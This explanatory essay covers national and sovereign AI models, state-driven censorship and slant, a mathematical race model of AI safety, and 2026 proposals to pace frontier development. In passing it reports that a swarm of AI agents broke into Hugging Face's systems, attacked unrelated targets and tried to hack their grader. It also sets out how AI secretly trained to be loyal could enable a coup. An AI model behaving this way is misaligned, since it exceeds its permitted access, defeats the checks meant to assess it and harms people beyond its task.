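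Retraining can add slant just as easily. Waight and colleagues trained an old Llama model on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state. Almost 80 per cent of the time, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to China's government than the original's. A government that wants a chatbot that favours it can therefore download a good foreign model and adapt it for very little money, without needing a frontier developer.

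### Pressure outside China

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which compared Western, Chinese and Russian models, found a similar pattern in the Russian ones. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and most often when asked about Russian-born politicians and other public figures. But many other models, including Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan, showed no clear pattern of protecting their own country. Google's Gemini, with its safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries.

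A country's law can also influence models made in other countries. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against Thailand's king, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy, even though the request came from Australia. The Oversight Board couldn't determine whether such refusals come from training data, deliberate rules or something else. It recommends that developers publish the requests they receive from governments and tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer.

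The United States has nothing like Article 4, and its constitutional protection of speech would make such a law hard to defend in court. The federal government does use its buying power. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A company can ignore the order and still sell to everyone else, so the order is much weaker than a condition for launching at all. But developers tend to sell much the same model to all their customers, so a change made to win a federal contract could affect users in other countries.

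Companies can also slant their models without government help. Waight and colleagues point out that xAI has acknowledged a change that steered Grok towards a particular political topic. This is another form of arbitrary power over foreign users, and it does less harm when they can switch to other chatbots.

### Three cases

China is the clearest case of **an authoritarian state that has its own models and blocks foreign ones**. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and OpenAI doesn't offer its services there anyway. Domestic models have made the Chinese state much less vulnerable to US pressure. They also give Chinese people good help with programming, schoolwork and many other things, which is a gain compared with having no AI. But they probably won't help anyone in China organise even a lawful petition.

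A good national model also makes it easier for a government to block foreign ones. A government that blocks every foreign model without offering an alternative holds back its own companies and universities, but it loses less the closer its national model comes to the frontier. Chatham House warns that governments can also use sovereign AI to automate surveillance and repression. Where a government does this, building a frontier model could leave people less free than failing to build one.

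**A democracy with no frontier model but several foreign suppliers** can leave its residents freer than its lack of a model suggests. Judging by the Oversight Board's test, someone in Australia who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a flyer against the Thai king would have got nothing in five attempts, but Grok would have written it. No Australian official had to approve either model. Australians also have courts and elections to protect them if their government tries to restrict what they can ask.

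Australians lack control over foreign governments. American authorities can compel American companies to hand over data, even data stored abroad, and most of the good suppliers are American. Running either a national model or a downloaded one on Australian machines would help. For personal freedom, having several suppliers in a free country seems clearly better than having one national model in an unfree country, but that is mostly because of the country's institutions and less because of the number of models.

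**A country whose citizens run open-weight models at home** comes closest to Pettit's ideal where companies are concerned. Nobody else can withdraw or change the model, or read the users' questions. Chatham House likewise considers relying on foreign open-source models much better than relying on foreign closed ones, although some dependence remains. Users inherit any restrictions the developer trained into the weights, but they can replace the model with a retrained version. Their government doesn't have to build anything, as long as some developer somewhere keeps publishing weights.

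Using a model privately gives people less protection against a determined government. Webster doubts that open models threaten the Communist Party's rule, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China still has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users post. A dissident could use a model at home to learn what happened in 1989 or to draft a leaflet, but distributing the leaflet would be as dangerous as before.

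### The case for national models

The best argument that national models make people freer is that they can support languages with few paying customers, in which commercial developers have little reason to invest. Someone who can use AI well only in a second language is at a disadvantage at school, at work and in dealing with officials, even though nobody has forbidden them anything. Chatham House lists several public projects that try to fill this gap, including Spain's Alia, which covers Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque, and Singapore's SEA-LION, which covers the languages of Southeast Asia.

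Measured gains are modest so far, and big foreign models have also become good at Korean. The argument is stronger for Basque or Khmer, which may not attract the same commercial effort. But serving them doesn't require a frontier developer. Fine-tuning an existing model and collecting good text would probably do more good for the same money.

National models may also reflect local values better than foreign ones. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, support greater national control but ask whose values a national model would reflect and how democratically legitimate that choice would be. In India, the central government owns the AI infrastructure, but the states are often responsible for questions of language and cultural acceptability. A single national model could impose the central government's preferences on people who could previously choose between several foreign models.

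The results on press freedom suggest that foreign models repeat official views most in the languages of countries where the state controls the media. Speakers of those languages most need a better model, but their own governments are the least likely to build one. A university abroad, or exiles with an open-weight model and a collection of independent journalism, might do more for them.

Access to models that give different answers is useful even to people who trust their own government. Pan and Xu point out that a censored model usually gives some reply, so users may not notice that anything is missing. A student who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist has no reason to doubt it until another model's answer contradicts it. This only helps if the models make different mistakes, and they may not if they are trained on the same state-scripted articles or on each other's answers.

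American models' answers already differ a good deal, as Claude's and Grok's did over the flyers, so people don't need a new country at the frontier to have a choice. A developer under a third government would matter more if the US government began pressing all American developers in the same direction, or stopped them from serving foreigners. It would then give people an independent source, if their own governments let them use it.

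## Whether more builders would make AI more dangerous

Another builder that came close to the leaders would make a serious accident more likely, because the leaders would have more reason to skimp on safety. A builder several months behind would add little to that pressure, though it could still spread dangerous abilities by publishing its weights. The few people who control the strongest systems could also gain power over everyone else, and a newcomer would reduce that danger only if it came close to the leaders.

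### A model of the race

The usual argument that having more builders intensifies the race goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the other teams took.

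A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is small, a team can overtake much more capable rivals by taking risks.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cut hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

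s = µ ÷ (e × n)

Each extra team lowers s, the level of safety precautions, because every team becomes less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. If µ, the importance of capability relative to safety, is at least e × n, the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams, all teams take full precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. But the most capable team still wins, so the danger comes mainly when every team is weak. If every team's capability is public, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

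The formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| What teams know | µ | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 4 | 4.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 4 | 12% | 17% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more risk, with two exceptions. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and µ is large enough, the risk is zero however many teams there are. When teams know only their own capability and µ is large, extra teams can lower the risk, because at least one team is likely to be capable enough to win without cutting corners on safety. At this level of enmity, three teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 2.7, and five are safer than two above about 3.8.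 The risk at those points is already down to about 10 and 5 per cent respectively, so this second exception applies only to races that are already fairly safe.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and it can offset the risk added by an extra team. With public capabilities and a µ of 1, a third team raises the risk from 42 to 53 per cent. If enmity fell from 0.5 to about 0.35 at the same time, the risk would stay at 42 per cent.

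Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race is always safest when the competitors don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A later model, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, finds that the effect of information depends on the gap between states, which compete less if they discover they are far apart and more if they discover they are close.

The original model probably exaggerates the effect of a third pole. It draws every team's capability from the same range, so a new team is as likely as any other to rank near the top, whereas real newcomers start well behind. If capabilities are public, a Korean or European developer that trails the second-placed team doesn't change the leader's safety. In late 2026 the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American, which means much of the competitive pressure comes from within one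 pole.

OpenAI's rules reflect that pressure. Since 2025, its safety framework has let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. But OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks this autumn to improve security, which a simple race model wouldn't predict. Liability and customers' demand for reliable systems can also encourage caution, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

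Experiments offer some support for the racing mechanism but little for an effect of the number of builders. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but increased the chance that a winner would lose everything. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference.

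The finding in the title, that falling behind makes people less careful, is less certain. It came from an analysis the researchers had not planned and was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest models.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with AI models as the players. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players. Some models lost track of the state of the game, so this is weak evidence about models and even weaker evidence about companies or governments.

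### The proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

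The plan has three steps, which developers need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

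Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody can enforce it in court. By November Amodei wanted legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

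On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal that developers agree not to cross common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss discussed earlier. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that shared standards would protect cautious companies from losing ground to careless ones. In the race model's terms, such a deal would stop teams from winning by lowering their safety.

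A limit based on perplexity would be easy to get around. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o although their losses were almost the same. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that companies' scores are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently and use different data. OpenAI does propose using other tests alongside perplexity.

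Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. However, the US and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### What a third or fourth pole would do to such a deal

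A single American law could bind all the leading developers, since they are all under one government. If one of them were European or Korean, another government would have to pass and enforce a similar law.

Each government would also have to trust more rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives an example in which American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider these outcomes equally bad, so they would build. They would prefer restraint only if they thought the chance of somebody else building one was below 10 per cent.

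| Rivals able to build | Highest chance of cheating that each may have |
|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Two | 5.1% |
| Three | 3.5% |

This extension of the example assumes that rivals decide independently. If they would build only in response to each other, one credible promise might reassure them all.

Verification is difficult even with one rival. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's speed limit with Cold War arms treaties, which limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

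A laggard may also have less reason than the leader to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be less bad, they can fall into a zone called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The model doesn't include a third state, but each additional laggard would be another state that might race while the leader pauses.

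But developers who are behind may not be able to take advantage of a pause. ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they rely so heavily on learning from American models. Each step up in capability also takes several times more computing power, so American companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests. A third pole that caught up by the same methods would have the same problem.

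How long the members of a deal can wait therefore depends mostly on the closest developer outside it. That developer is currently Chinese and about seven months behind, or nine if ChinaTalk is right that public release dates understate the American lead by two months. A Korean developer would shorten the wait only if it overtook the Chinese one and stayed outside the deal.

A democratic newcomer would probably be invited under Amodei's second step, but it might not want to accept limits set by companies already ahead. The New Indian Express, which places India third, says every measure meant to slow China would slow India too. A deal that guaranteed other countries access to the leaders' models would give them less reason to stay outside it and build their own.

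### Misuse of models that anyone can download

Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Attackers find open-weight models appealing because they can run them privately and change their settings without the developer watching.

The finding shows that criminals use such models, which is to be expected given how many people use them. It doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without DeepSeek, or whether the attackers could have used another model. Closed models can be dangerous too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems came from OpenAI, and nobody had stolen or misused them.

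An attacker will choose the most useful model with the weakest protection, so another builder adds to the danger if its model becomes that choice. A new open-weight model gives attackers almost nothing if it is worse than Moonshot's or Alibaba's, but a better one adds to what they can do, even if its developer first removes some hacking functions, as Chinese developers now do. A better model would also do the most for ordinary users' access, so a government can't widen access much through open weights without some of this risk.

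Limiting the number of frontier builders would delay the spread of dangerous abilities more than prevent it, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. The delay could still help if defenders used it to fix their software, as the members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing did.

### Too few builders

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says AI could go badly wrong if people lose control of it or if one company or country gains too much power through it. According to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, he told employees it would be terrible if one company's AI improved itself so quickly that the company could "melt" everyone else's chips.

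In 2025, researchers at Forethought described how a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. AI systems that do this work might remove that need. Leaders could openly make such systems loyal to themselves, or a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to one person before the army and ministries adopt it. A few people might also keep the best tools for hacking and planning to themselves.

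OpenAI argues that competition helps to prevent such concentration. Another builder would certainly make it harder for one group to have sole use of the strongest AI. A builder in another country could also help that country resist domination from abroad. But it wouldn't stop a president from using loyal AI systems at home, and a country with a single state-backed developer would be one more place where that could happen.

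A rival is also a much better counterweight if it is close behind, but in the race model a close rival makes the leader less careful. When capabilities are public and enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes full precautions, while one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. A balanced field therefore protects people from domination but leads to more accidents, unless laws or inspectors keep developers careful whatever their lead.

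The inspectors proposed so far are not very independent. Bank examiners work for the regulator, as The New Indian Express points out, but AI companies choose and contract their evaluators. thezvi finds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. Evaluators who answered to a court or a legislature would be a stronger check, and a country could appoint them however many developers it had.

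Strict rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei proposes. Exempting smaller models would help start-ups, but not a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

The proposals would therefore reduce different risks:

| Proposal | Accidents from racing | Misuse | Unchecked power |
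|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Lower | Lower if they test safeguards | Lower if they answer to an outside authority |
| Common limits for American developers | Lower while outsiders stay behind | Delayed | May rise if newcomers can't catch up |
| Limits that also bind China | Lower still, if verifiable | Delayed for longer | Depends on who controls the inspectors |
| Another closed builder near the frontier | Higher | Little change if its safeguards hold | Lower between countries, but not at home |
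| Another open-weight builder near the frontier | Higher | Higher | Lower for those with enough machines |
| One joint laboratory replacing several | Lower | Little change | Higher unless members can control it |

Armstrong and his co-authors favour mergers because they reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. But a joint laboratory reduces the number of teams only if its members would otherwise have built frontier models separately. A laboratory founded jointly by countries with no frontier developer would add a team to the race.
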